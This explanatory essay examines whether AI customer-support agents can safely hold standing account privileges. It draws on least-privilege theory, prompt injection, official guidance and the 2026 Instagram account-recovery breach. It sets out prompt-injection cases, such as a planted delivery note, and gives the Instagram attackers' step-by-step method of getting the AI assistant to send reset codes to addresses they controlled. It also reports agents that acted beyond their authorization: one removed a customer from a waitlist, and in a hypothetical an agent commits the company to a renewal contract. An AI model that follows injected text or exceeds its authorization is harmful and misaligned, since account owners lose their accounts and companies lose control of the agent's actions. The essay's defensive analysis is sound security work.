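# Whether an AI agent can safely hold the standing privileges that customer support requires

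## What support agents are allowed to do, and what makes a privilege standing

A support agent is an AI system that talks with a company's customers and can act on the company's systems through software tools. It might look up an order, pay a refund, replace the email address on an account or reset a password. Earlier chatbots could only answer questions, so a customer who wanted something changed had to wait for a support employee to decide whether to change it. *When AI Agents Take Actions* (Willing, 2026) traces how agents took over that work and introduced a different kind of mistake. An agent that gets something wrong can send money to the wrong person instead of just giving a bad answer, as a chatbot would.

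The agent needs permissions to do this work, and the company has to decide how broad to make them. It is easy to grant them once, at set-up, for every customer and every conversation. Security engineers use the term "standing privilege" for a permission that its holder has all the time, whether or not the current task needs it. They disagree about whether an agent can become trustworthy enough to hold a standing privilege over customers' accounts, or whether the permission has to be narrowed however good the agent is.

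### From a message to a changed account

A support agent is built around a large language model, which on its own can only produce text. The surrounding software provides tools, which are small functions such as "find order" or "issue refund" that each connect to one company system. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model uses them. The model receives a description of each tool and writes a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes a reply to the customer or another request. The company's instructions, the customer's message and the order record all reach the model as text.

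Fin, a support agent from the software company Intercom, can handle a refund when a customer reports a damaged item. It asks for the order number, fetches the order from the shop's sales system and runs ordinary code to check whether the purchase falls inside the return window, for example 30 days. It also asks for a description of the damage or a photograph, which it can inspect. If the refund is below a limit that the shop has set ($100 in Intercom's example), Fin approves it and pays through the payment service. Above the limit, it collects the facts and passes the case to a person.

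The return window and the $100 limit are outside checks run by ordinary software, so no wording in the conversation can change their result. But the model judges whether the photograph shows real damage. A customer with a convincing fake could therefore get a refund of $99 but not $101. Because the limit applies to each refund separately, it doesn't stop the same customer from coming back for another $99.

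### The ladder of privileges

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends sorting an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. For support work, an ordering by the harm that one misuse can do looks roughly like this:

| Privilege | Harm from one misuse | Can the company undo it? |
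|---|---|---|
| Read help pages and opening hours | A customer gets a wrong answer | Yes, with a correction |
| Read a customer's orders, address or case notes | A stranger learns private information | No |
| Cancel an order or move a booking | A missed delivery or appointment | Usually, if someone notices in time |
| Pay a refund or issue a coupon | Lost money, up to any limit on the payment | Sometimes |
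| Change the email address or phone number on an account | Login codes and warnings go to a stranger | Yes, but the owner may not hear of the change |
| Reset a password, change two-factor login, restore access | A stranger controls the account | In part: the owner can get the account back, but not what the stranger read, sent or spent |

The privileges don't become steadily harder to reverse from the top row to the bottom. Nobody can take back a disclosed address, even though reading seems harmless compared with paying out money. The two lowest rows are also more alike than they look, because many services send password reset links to the email address on file. Whoever can change that address can usually reset the password a minute later, so an agent that may change email addresses but not passwords still holds much of the power to give an account away.

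Companies draw coarser lines. Salesforce's *Learn About Authentication for Subagents and Actions*, training material for its agent-building product Agentforce, divides actions into public and private. Only private actions, such as cancelling an appointment, updating personal information or requesting a refund, require proof of identity; public ones, such as giving store hours, don't. The company that deploys the agent decides which actions are private, and its choices can be odd. In a training exercise in Salesforce's *Test With and Without Authentication*, customers must enter a code to hear about their support case but can cancel an order without one.

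### Three kinds of breadth

How long a privilege lasts determines whether it is standing. How dangerous it is also depends on its reach, meaning how many accounts it covers and which actions it allows. The Australian guidance recommends limiting all three, so that an agent has only "the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed".

An agent's access can cover too many accounts, allow too many actions or last too long, and each fault can occur without the others. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a calendar bot that can open everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. In Willing's example, an agent has to read a balance, but its access token also lets it edit the balance. The guidance's hypothetical support case involves access that lasts too long. A company gives a ticket-handling agent broad access at start-up, and the agent keeps relying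 on that approval. An attacker who takes over an add-on scheduling component can then call account functions that should have required a fresh check for every request.

Narrowing one kind of breadth does not narrow the others. A customer-bound permission to change email addresses reaches only the account of the customer who has proved their identity in the current session, but it could last all year. A task-scoped permission, which the company grants for one task and withdraws afterwards, could expire within minutes but open every account until then. Time limits written for people may be especially loose for software. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Killing Standing Privileges* (2025) suggests windows of 30 to 60 minutes for routine administrative changes and would put AI agents under the same controls as human administrators. An agent that replies every five seconds can send 360 replies in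 half an hour in a single conversation, and it can hold many conversations at once.

### Whose permission the agent uses

An agent can use the permissions of the person it is talking to, or it can hold its own. In Agentforce, according to Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions*, an agent that serves employees acts under the identity of the employee who made the request, while an agent that serves customers acts under its own identity. ServiceNow's *Permissions-based access control* describes how administrators can list the roles that an agent may inherit from the person who calls it. Borrowed permissions limit the damage an agent can do, since a junior clerk cannot get it to do what the clerk could not do alone.

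Customers have little access of their own to delegate to a support agent. They have no login to the refund system, and a customer who is locked out has no working login at all. So the company gives the agent its own service account, which all conversations share. The database behind that account cannot distinguish a request made for the real customer from one made for an impostor.

Salesforce addresses this by tying each private action to the verified customer. Ordinary software stores an identification number after the customer passes verification, and the action must not show or change anything that does not belong to that number. This makes the permission customer-bound in effect. But the limit is enforced in each action's code, and the underlying service account can still have broad access, so one action written without the ownership check is enough to expose other customers' data.

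### One conversation about an email address

Suppose a customer, Ana, asks an online shop to change the email address on her account. *Secure Service Agents with Customer Verification* (Ozil, 2025) describes a sequence for handling such a request. The agent asks for her username or current email address, and a tool sends a code there. Ana types the code into the chat. A second tool checks it against the one sent, confirms that she is a known customer, and records her identity and that she passed. The tool that changes addresses becomes available only after this, and it always takes the account number from that record rather than from the conversation.

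The steps up to and including the code are authentication, which establishes who someone is. Authorization determines what that person may do. Ana could prove that she is Ana and still be refused a change to her brother's account. The shop might also let an agent change a delivery address after checking a code, but send every change of email address to a human employee.

A code sent to the address on file shows that the person in the chat can read Ana's mail, but a code sent to the *new* address shows only that they can read the new address, which a thief can do as easily as Ana. Other methods prove less than a code sent to the address on file. In one example in the Fin guide, the agent asks for an email address, a date of birth and the last four digits of a payment card, and Intercom's *Fin Tasks explained* offers a security question as an alternative to an emailed code. A relative or anyone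 with a stolen customer list may know all of these. If Ana wants the change because she has lost her old mailbox, she cannot receive a code there, and her request becomes one for account recovery, the kind of work in which Instagram suffered a breach in 2026.

A thief could write in Ana's place and add that the security team has already confirmed her identity, so the agent should go straight to the change. The thief could also plant a similar line in a delivery note, where the agent will find it the next time it opens her order. Both are examples of prompt injection, which means placing text in what a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the weakness to how the models work. A database can keep commands and data apart, but a language model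 only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Training can make the model likely to separate the shop's instructions from the thief's, but nothing enforces the separation. David C calls such a system an inherently confusable deputy, after the confused deputy, an older security term for a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it.

If the tool requires the record of a passed check, it will reject the change even if the thief's message leads the model to submit it. If the model alone decides whether Ana has proved her identity, the message may be enough for the thief to succeed. The planted delivery note is harder to stop. The real Ana could get in touch and enter her code correctly, and the note could then lead the model to fill in the thief's address instead of hers. A customer-bound permission would allow that change because Ana is the real customer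 and the account is hers. Salesforce tells developers to have the agent ask the customer to confirm any change to data, which would help here if the confirmation shows the exact address the software will save.

### What current products permit

Support agents already on the market can change how users log in to their accounts. In March, Meta began a worldwide launch of its AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram (Meta, 2026). According to the announcement, the assistant could reset passwords and change profile and privacy settings, among other actions, first on Facebook and later on Instagram. Meta had also begun offering it to people who could not log in, starting with selected cases in the United States and Canada. Meta's *Customer support* page also lists changing contact information, setting up two-factor login and helping users regain an account.

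By late 2026, Intercom's *Changelog & Release Notes* listed ready-made connections to three online shop systems through which Fin, its support agent, can look up a customer's orders and payment history, cancel or update orders, and issue refunds and coupons. Fin also handles account recovery for games companies. Intercom says more than 7,000 businesses use Fin. Each business decides which systems to connect and which limits to set, so two shops with the same agent can run very different risks.

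### Two positions

One position is that an agent can earn broad standing permissions, as a new employee does. The company starts it on low-risk work, measures how often it errs, and widens its access as the record grows. Intercom sells tools for this, which let a company test a change to Fin on simulated customers, release it to a share of conversations, and expand the release as results come in. The Australian guidance also recommends phased deployment, with access that grows or shrinks according to continuous evaluation.

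The case for earned trust rests partly on the drawbacks of narrow permissions. Extra identity checks lengthen conversations and annoy honest customers, as Willing notes. Somebody must also approve the exceptions, and people approve too readily. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission requests. It may also be impossible to say in advance what the agent will need. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) pose this as an open question to the industry in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, which is still collecting comments.

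These sources support widening an agent's permissions gradually, but none argues for a permanent permission over every account. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, and using agents only for low-risk tasks. The strong form of the earned-trust position takes the logic of phased deployment further than these sources do.

The opposing position is that the permission model must change however good the agent becomes. David C thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and advises designers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use. He endorses the rule that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An agent reading a message from someone who has not yet proved that she is Ana could then do only what a stranger may do. Surapani and colleagues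 use access control theory to reach a similar conclusion, treating the model's request as an input to an authorization decision that other software must make. NHI Mgmt Group's *AI agents should not hold standing privileges in enterprise IAM* rejects standing grants outright, because a company that sets access once, at configuration, assumes that the agent's needs will not change.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a design between the two. Their agent would start with a small permanent set of permissions and borrow more for limited periods, and the owner could enlarge the permanent set if the agent repeatedly had a legitimate need for more. Some combinations would stay prohibited regardless of the agent's record, such as reading untrusted text, seeing sensitive data and being able to change something in the same session. Ordinary support work generally involves all three, so a strict version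 of the rule would forbid Ana's email change unless the company split the job up. Parkinson and colleagues leave open how well the design would work.

Almost everyone in this debate would start an agent on narrow permissions, but they disagree about what could justify widening them. A record of ten thousand correctly handled requests from honest customers is weak evidence of how an agent will handle one that a thief spent a week composing. Those who think agents can earn wider permissions therefore need evidence of how often agents fail under deliberate attack, weighed against the number of accounts a failure would expose. Those who want permissions kept narrow permanently need to show that checks outside the agent can stop the thief and still let a customer back into her account when she has lost access to her old mailbox.

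## What security theory says about trusting the agent

Engineers who would keep an agent's permissions narrow, however good the agent becomes, draw on two ideas decades older than language models. The principle of least privilege, from 1975, concerns how much access a program should have. A confused deputy, a term from 1988, is a program that uses its access on behalf of the wrong person.

### Least privilege

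Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) gave the classic statement of the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They supported it mainly because it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error" (quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog, *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege*, 2005), and much less because of attackers. It also reduces the ways privileged programs can affect one another, which makes improper uses less likely.

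GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes an accident in which an AI agent working on one user's request removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. A permission limited to the user's own place on the list would not have allowed the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded by repeating its advice against giving agents broad access.

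The smallest set of privileges is easy to work out when the job is fixed. A phone app does a few known things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that an agent's job isn't known until a user describes it in a sentence. If a programmer asks an agent to comment on a particular bug report, it needs only to open that report and write in the comment box. If the programmer then asks for a summary, the right permissions change. By then the agent has read the report, which may contain text from an attacker. The company can clear the agent's memory before working out the new permissions, but then the agent forgets the conversation.

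This problem is easier for a shop, because most customers want one of perhaps twenty things and the shop can decide in advance what access each requires. But a customer who starts by asking about a late parcel can go on to ask for a change of email address. The shop then has to widen the agent's access after the agent has read whatever was in the order record.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

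In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls "a nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and name a file where it should save debugging notes. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it a licence to write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. One user learned the file's name and told the compiler to save the debugging notes there. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had a licence for that directory, and the billing information was lost.

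The compiler was supposed to use the customer's authority for the notes and its own for the statistics, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using. Hardy considers having the compiler refuse to save notes in the system directory, but some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. If the compiler instead refused the billing file by name, someone would have to update it whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two.

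A support agent can go wrong in the same way. Its service account can write to every customer's record, much as the compiler's licence covered every file in the directory. Suppose a stranger types Ana's account number into the chat and asks for a new email address. The database allows the change because the agent has permission to edit Ana's record, and nothing checks whether the stranger does.

Hardy's remedy is the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to use a particular object. The user would hand the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing the file's name. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability to hand over. In a shop, software would issue a ticket after Ana passes her identity check, and the ticket would open only her record. The tool for changing addresses would have no field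 for an account number, so a stranger could not change Ana's address by typing her number. This is the strictest form of customer-bound permission, because no broad service account remains behind it.

The comparison is limited because nobody could persuade Hardy's compiler to do anything. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy in which the agent acts on text from an outside source with the authority of the person who gave it its task. The agent has permission to open an order record, and outsiders can leave text in it. A ticket for Ana's record therefore doesn't stop a planted delivery note from making the agent misuse a permission that Ana really has.

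### The argument against relying on the model

These ideas combine into an argument that is meant to apply to a support agent of any quality:

1. A support agent has to read text from strangers.
2. No known method makes a language model reliably separate instructions from data.
3. The agent holds authority that the stranger lacks.
4. An attacker who fails can try again.
5. So the decision to allow an action must not rest on the model's judgment.

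Support agents read text written by strangers. A shop can reduce this exposure by making customers log in before they chat, but someone may log in with a stolen password, and delivery notes and attachments can come from people other than the customer. A login requirement would also shut out customers who need help logging in.

The claim about separating instructions from data has wide support. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs". Christodorescu and colleagues explain the weakness through the trusted computing base, the part of a system that everything else depends on for its security. It normally consists of hardware and code that behave predictably. A language model that decides who gets access becomes part of that base, but nobody can prove that it will always enforce a rule. Even if it refuses improper requests 99% of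 the time, attackers can look for the other 1%, using automated search to find harmless-looking text that makes it break a rule.

They also point out that users often want an agent to follow instructions it finds along the way. An agent summarizing a bug report may rightly decide to read a second report that the first one mentions. In a shop, the agent should take into account a delivery note that says "leave the parcel with the neighbour". That note differs from a thief's in who wrote it and how much it would change, but an agent usually has poor information about who wrote what.

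This premise describes what researchers know now. Christodorescu and colleagues suspect that provable defenses built on a probabilistic model may be impossible, but they have not shown it. The premise could also be true of a model that resists nearly every attack, because such a model could still be unreliable in the sense meant here.

The company decides whether the agent has authority that the person in the chat lacks. If the agent could do only what that person may do, a thief would gain nothing by deceiving it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests asking what is the most serious action an agent can complete before an independent decision is required. An agent that can reset any password with no outside check can cause a customer to lose an account. One that can only draft a request might at most disclose what it read while drafting. Account recovery is the hard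 case because a locked-out customer has no working authority for the agent to use.

If each attempted attack succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of success and 300 give 95%. If a better model cuts *p* to one in 10,000, the chance over 100 attempts falls to 1%, but 10,000 attempts raise it back to 63%.

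Real attempts are not independent. The same message may keep failing for the same reason, while an attacker who reads the refusals can learn from them. The company can also limit attempts with ordinary software, for example by blocking changes to an account after five failures. That helps Ana if someone is targeting her account. It does much less against a thief who tries 10,000 accounts once each, because the company would need to notice that the attempts were connected.

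Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion follows only if a successful attack costs more than the check that would prevent it. This is plainly false for reading out opening hours, may be false for a $5 coupon, and is usually true for a password reset. The conclusion also allows the model to refuse or escalate a suspicious request that has passed every outside check. OpenAI's guide similarly says that untrusted text should not *independently* authorize consequential actions.

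The argument is a stronger objection to the reach of a standing privilege than to its duration. It is consistent with a permission that lasts all year but reaches only the verified customer's account. Short-lived permissions reduce a different risk, which is theft. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can steal long-lived keys and then pose as the agent, and a key that expires in ten minutes is less useful to a thief.

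### What defenders of the agent can reply

Companies already give these privileges to people who can be deceived. Nobody can prove that an employee will always follow the rules, and a caller who fails with one employee can call back and reach another. If the argument rules out agents, it appears to rule out support staff too. A consistent defender of least privilege would accept part of that conclusion, since Saltzer and Schroeder's principle covers users as well as programs, and many employees probably have more access than they need.

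An agent still differs from an employee. OpenAI's guide describes a hypothetical agent that processes invoices and notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse. The agent needs the software to do its work, so it tries to pay for a renewal. The supplier and the amount may be within its limits, but nobody has authorized it to commit the company to a contract. An employee would recognize a new commitment and ask, and conventional software would stop because its rules didn't cover the case, but the agent may carry on. Its mistakes are also likely to repeat. Wording that fools it in one conversation may work in thousands of others until someone changes the agent, whereas two employees might react differently to the same story. However, an agent doesn't get tired or accept bribes. Which is safer depends on how often each fails with the same privilege, so the record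 of human staff matters.

Models also improve, and a low enough failure rate might be good enough. No company demands perfection from its other defenses. If finding a successful attack costs $500 and the average account is worth $20 to a thief, few thieves will bother. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reports that researchers at Princeton want agents in critical infrastructure to be 99.9% to 99.999% reliable. If an agent were 99.999% reliable against attackers, about ten in a million attempts would still succeed. That might be tolerable for accounts that hold little more than a delivery address, but it would be harder to accept for accounts that hold savings.

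The difficulty is knowing whether an agent has reached such a rate. Attackers adapt to the defense they face, and a test contains only the attacks its designers thought of. Wallsten and Oh Lam note that two policy organizations cite adaptive attacks that got past defenses more than 90% of the time. That figure comes from attacks on defenses against prompt injection and related tricks in general. Measuring how support agents perform requires experiments on support agents.

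A different reply is that some support decisions need judgment that no fixed rule captures. Someone whose bag was stolen abroad may have lost her phone, saved passwords and access to her mailbox at once. Whoever helps her has to weigh unusual evidence, and a rule strict enough to stop every thief would probably lock her out too. The invoice example supports this reply, because limits on supplier and amount would have let the renewal through, and only someone who understood the task could see what was wrong with it.

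Companies can often limit what an agent's judgment can authorize, as a shop does when it caps the refunds that Fin may approve from a photograph. Account recovery can't be limited this way, because the decision is whether the person is the owner, and a wrong yes gives an impostor everything in the account. Avoiding reliance on the model is therefore hardest in account recovery, where it matters most.

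The outside check can also be wrong or missing. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating the model as an untrusted user whose every action the surrounding software must check. The paper also examines four popular agents that run on people's own computers, and several of their protections failed against attackers of modest ability. In all four, the controls on file access ran with the same privileges as the code that handled incoming messages, so nothing protected the controls if that code was compromised. These were personal assistants, not support agents, but companies build support agents from similar parts.

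Hardy's story is also a warning about outside checks. The last time he wrote down Tymshare's rule for when a program could open a file, it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". Each new exception opened holes in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke programs that had a good reason to open the file. A shop that starts with a simple ownership check and then adds exceptions for gifts, family accounts and business customers could run into the same problems.

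A hole in ordinary software is worse than a fallible model in that it works every time for anyone who finds it. But engineers can reproduce the hole, fix it and test the fix, whereas they have no comparable way to fix a model's tendency to be fooled by a plausible story. A software check also has to be placed where it can tell what the agent is doing. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a rule about mouse clicks and keystrokes means very little. If the agent calls a tool named "change email address", software can check that request directly. If the agent clicks through the same web pages as human staff, the check has to be deeper in the system, where software can tell what the clicks would do.

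### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta published the *Agents Rule of Two* in October 2025 as a practical answer to prompt injection. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse such attacks, it advises, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally

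An agent that needs all three should act only with a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation", because a serious attack has to pass through all three stages. In Meta's example, a spam message tells an email assistant to collect the owner's private mail and send it to the attacker. The owner can stop this by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, keeping it away from private mail, or approving each message before it goes out.

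Ordinary support work combines all three properties, as Ana's request for a new email address does. Even a question about a parcel can combine them, because the agent reads a stranger's message, opens a private record and sends part of it to whoever is in the chat. Removing any one property makes the agent much less useful. It can answer only general questions without account data, and if it can't act, it can only collect requests for an employee to read later.

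Meta's closest example is a travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's private details. Meta would require human confirmation before the assistant makes a reservation or pays a deposit. This works well when the danger comes from a web page and the person confirming is the one whose money is at stake. In customer support, the person in the chat may be the thief, who would simply confirm. Asking Ana to approve the new address protects her from a planted delivery note but not from someone pretending to be her.

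So the approval has to come from outside the conversation. An emailed code that ordinary software checks might count as the other means of validation Meta allows, at least for a customer who can still open her old mailbox. Meta gives no numerical threshold for "reliable", and it warns that designs that follow the rule can still fail, for example when users confirm a warning without reading it. It also presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. A company could comply with the rule by having an employee approve every change, yet still let the agent's service account open every customer's record.

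### What official guidance advises

Official and expert advice mostly agrees with the argument. The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of research priorities from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries. In its companion report on managing agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) make least privilege the first of ten principles. They tell developers to attach permissions to an agent's current task rather than to its lasting identity, and to require explicit authorization before it gains more access. Applied strictly, this advice would rule out most standing privileges. They also report that OWASP, a software security non-profit, prescribes checking access before a tool runs, limiting how often the agent can call tools, and looking for attempts to get around the limits.

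So far, NIST has mainly collected views. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) drew more than 80 substantive filings. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that filers most often recommended the combination of least privilege with isolation and supervision while the agent runs. Several filers wanted at least one layer of enforcement outside the model. NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

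The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give the most detailed instructions. They recommend issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them, and making the agent prove its identity again before every privileged request. They also say that system designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

All this advice rests more on reasoning than on data. The agencies illustrate the confused deputy problem with a hypothetical purchasing agent that has broad access to financial systems. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent did everything. The mechanism is believable, but a hypothetical scenario cannot show how common such attacks are. The agencies also say that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible"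 to reliably validate an agent's security. That is hard to reconcile with their advice to widen an agent's access based on continuous evaluation.

Bengio and colleagues treat recommendations that several organizations reached independently as signals of convergence, though they call their findings exploratory. The sources are only partly independent, since Bengio and colleagues' list of hazards draws on the Australian guidance and on OWASP, and OpenAI's guide cites OWASP and NIST. Many of the firms that wrote to NIST also sell identity or monitoring products, and Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that a company can gain a lasting advantage when its design becomes the standard. OpenAI has a commercial interest in companies using more agents, so its advice to restrict them counts for somewhat more. It tells customers to keep authorization controls that still work when an agent is mistaken or misaligned,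 and to issue short-lived credentials limited to the task.

### Agents in combination

Large support operations may use several agents, whose combined permissions can be broad even if each agent's are narrow. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that reviewing permissions one at a time misses two kinds of power. An agent that cannot open any account may still be able to approve access for others, for example by marking a customer's identity as confirmed. An agent may also influence another agent that can do what it cannot. Suppose an intake agent writes case notes, and a refund agent reads them and pays refunds. The intake agent has no access to money, but a stranger who persuades it to write "damage confirmed, refund approved" may still get paid.

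Parisel proposes drawing the agents as a network. One agent connects to another if their permissions together span a large enough part of the company and either the first can write something the second reads or the two can communicate directly. He measures the span between two resources as *F* × 2^−(2*D*+1), where *D* is the depth of the smallest organizational unit that contains both resources (the whole company is at depth 0) and *F* ranges from 1 to 2 depending on how sensitive the resources are.

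Suppose the case notes belong to the support department and the refund agent also reads payment records in the finance department. Only the company as a whole contains both, so *D* is 0 and the span is between 0.5 and 1. If both resources belonged to the support department, *D* would be 1 and the span would be at most 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, the company would flag the pair of agents in the first case but not in the second. It could then examine everything an agent could do through the agents it connects to, and add a check where the combination is dangerous.

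The measure captures distance across the organization, not the severity of an action, which leaves a gap for customer support. A planted note and the email address it targets could be in the same customer record, at a distance of zero. Parisel leaves such cases to ordinary least privilege and offers his theory as an addition to it. Each company chooses its own threshold, and a connection in the network means that influence is possible, not that an attack would succeed. He illustrates the method on a representative company but does not test it against real incidents. His central point, which doesn't depend on the formula, is that splitting a powerful agent into several weak ones doesn't reduce the danger if the weak ones trust whatever the others write.

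### Frequency and cost

A company deciding whether an agent may reset passwords needs to know how many people will attack it, what share of the attempts will succeed, how much each success will harm the company and its customers, and how many honest customers a stricter check would turn away. Security theory describes how an attack could work but doesn't provide these numbers. The 99% in Christodorescu and colleagues' example is illustrative and wasn't measured. A company that stores customers' shoe sizes and one that holds their savings could both accept every premise of the argument and still reasonably make different choices.

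## The Instagram account recovery breach of 2026

In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts by getting an AI support tool to send password resets to email addresses they controlled. Meta, which owns Instagram, put the number of victims at 20,225 at most. The tool was meant to restore access for people who could not log in, but it could also act on the accounts of people who had never contacted support.

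### Why Meta automated account recovery

Meta had faced years of criticism for leaving locked-out users with nobody to contact. A *Class Action Complaint* (2024), filed in a US federal court, alleged that the company had gutted its support team in mass layoffs and then did nothing for users who lost their accounts to hackers. It cited a letter in which state attorneys general told Meta that complaints about account takeovers had risen by 270% to 740% in a year. The complaint presents only one side, but Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) also describes the support chatbot as Meta's response to a longstanding lack of human help.

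Meta had already been loosening and speeding up account recovery. Its *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) announced simpler verification, better recognition of users' usual devices and locations, and an optional selfie video as further proof of identity. It reported that hacked users in the United States and Canada were recovering their accounts over 30% more often than before. At that point, Meta was testing the AI assistant only on Facebook.

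The worldwide launch followed on March 19, 2026. In the announcement, Meta promised that people would keep a key role in its riskiest content enforcement decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts, but it made no such promise about account recovery.

### How the attack worked

The news site 404 Media broke the story on June 1. There, Koebler (2026), in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, described videos and instructions that hackers had shared on the messaging app Telegram. The method went like this:

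1. The attacker uses a VPN, a service that disguises where a connection comes from, to appear to be in the account owner's area.
2. The attacker starts a password reset for the owner's username, asks for more help and opens a chat with the assistant.
3. The attacker asks the assistant to link a new email address to the account.
4. The assistant sends an eight-digit code to the new address, and the attacker copies it into the chat.
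5. The attacker sets a new password and logs in.

The process looked like a security check because it used a code, but the code went to the address the attacker had just supplied. In *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by tricking Meta AI support chatbot*, Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026) confirmed for TechCrunch that the mailbox shown in one video had received such a code.

Reports differ on why the attacker needed the right location. Franceschi-Bicchierai describes the VPN as a way to avoid setting off Instagram's automatic protections. MacRumors (2026) infers that Meta treated location as evidence of ownership. It adds that some attackers also had to provide a selfie and used AI to get past that check. Location was a weak signal either way, because the attacker could choose it. Hackers circulated lists of desirable usernames with the city for each.

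Meta's March announcement had described an AI system that stopped a takeover after detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. Using a VPN hides the new location.

Some attackers wanted publicity and posted pro-Iranian images on the dormant Obama White House account and the account of the US Space Force's chief master sergeant. Others wanted short usernames, which people buy and sell. According to the security journalist Krebs (2026), the hackers claimed to have taken names worth more than half a million dollars in total. Each attempt needed only a VPN and a short chat, so attackers could profit even from an account worth very little.

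### When the abuse began and when it stopped

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list the breach as occurring on April 17 and being discovered on May 31, 44 days later. Koebler reports that a Telegram channel had already posted about the flaw at the end of March, less than two weeks after the worldwide launch, and later wrote that the method had been "quietly working for months".

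These dates are compatible. A few people may have known of the flaw before anyone used it widely, or April 17 may be the earliest misuse that Meta could find in its records. The company has not explained how it chose that date. The evidence for earlier abuse is a claim by people who trade in such methods, so April 17 is the better-supported start date.

According to Krebs, instructions for exploiting the flaw began to spread across several Telegram channels on May 31, the same day Meta says it discovered the flaw. Vandals had just defaced some very visible accounts, so publicity may have alerted the company. Its own monitoring could have caught the flaw much earlier. If resets were supposed to go only to addresses already on file, none should have gone anywhere else, and a daily software count of any that did would have exposed the problem on the first day.

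Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a June 5 letter to Nebraska's attorney general, states that the company disabled the tool on the day it discovered the breach. Meta also cancelled the outstanding reset links and required an identity check for every potentially affected account. On June 1, a company spokesman said Meta had resolved the issue.

Users kept reporting takeovers after that, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* and Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked*. Members of one Telegram channel claimed, contrary to Meta's letter, that Meta had only removed the "Get Support" button, so scripts could still reach the assistant behind it. Some of the alarm may have come from the clean-up, since the spokesman warned that affected users might receive password reset notices. Such notices would not explain reports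 of accounts lost after the announcement, and the public evidence doesn't establish whether the shutdown was complete on May 31.

### What the figure of 20,225 counts

Meta told Maine that the breach affected 20,225 people, including 30 in the state, and told Nebraska that it affected 37 people there. According to its letter to Nebraska, Meta counted users whose passwords someone had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor login, and whose accounts an unauthorized person had probably entered. Two-factor login requires a code from the owner's phone or an authenticator app as well as the password.

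Meta calls its figure an upper bound because some of the people who reset those passwords may have been the real owners. SecurityWeek follows Meta's wording and notes that the true number could be smaller, but This Week in Security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* says "at least" 20,225 people. The figure is an upper bound only if Meta's criteria caught every victim. It would exclude anyone who lost an account despite having two-factor login, and any victim from before April 17 whom Meta's records missed.

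This figure counts only successful attacks, so it can't be used to calculate how often attacks on a support agent succeed, which security theory doesn't establish either. Meta also hasn't published how many genuine owners the tool helped in the same weeks. Hypothetically, if it restored two million accounts to their owners, about 1% of its resets went to thieves. If it restored 100,000, about 17% did. A company would need the actual total to weigh the benefit of such a tool against its harm.

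The count averages roughly 460 accounts a day over the 44 days, but many of the takeovers may have happened in the last few days, when the instructions were circulating widely.

### Two-factor login as a check

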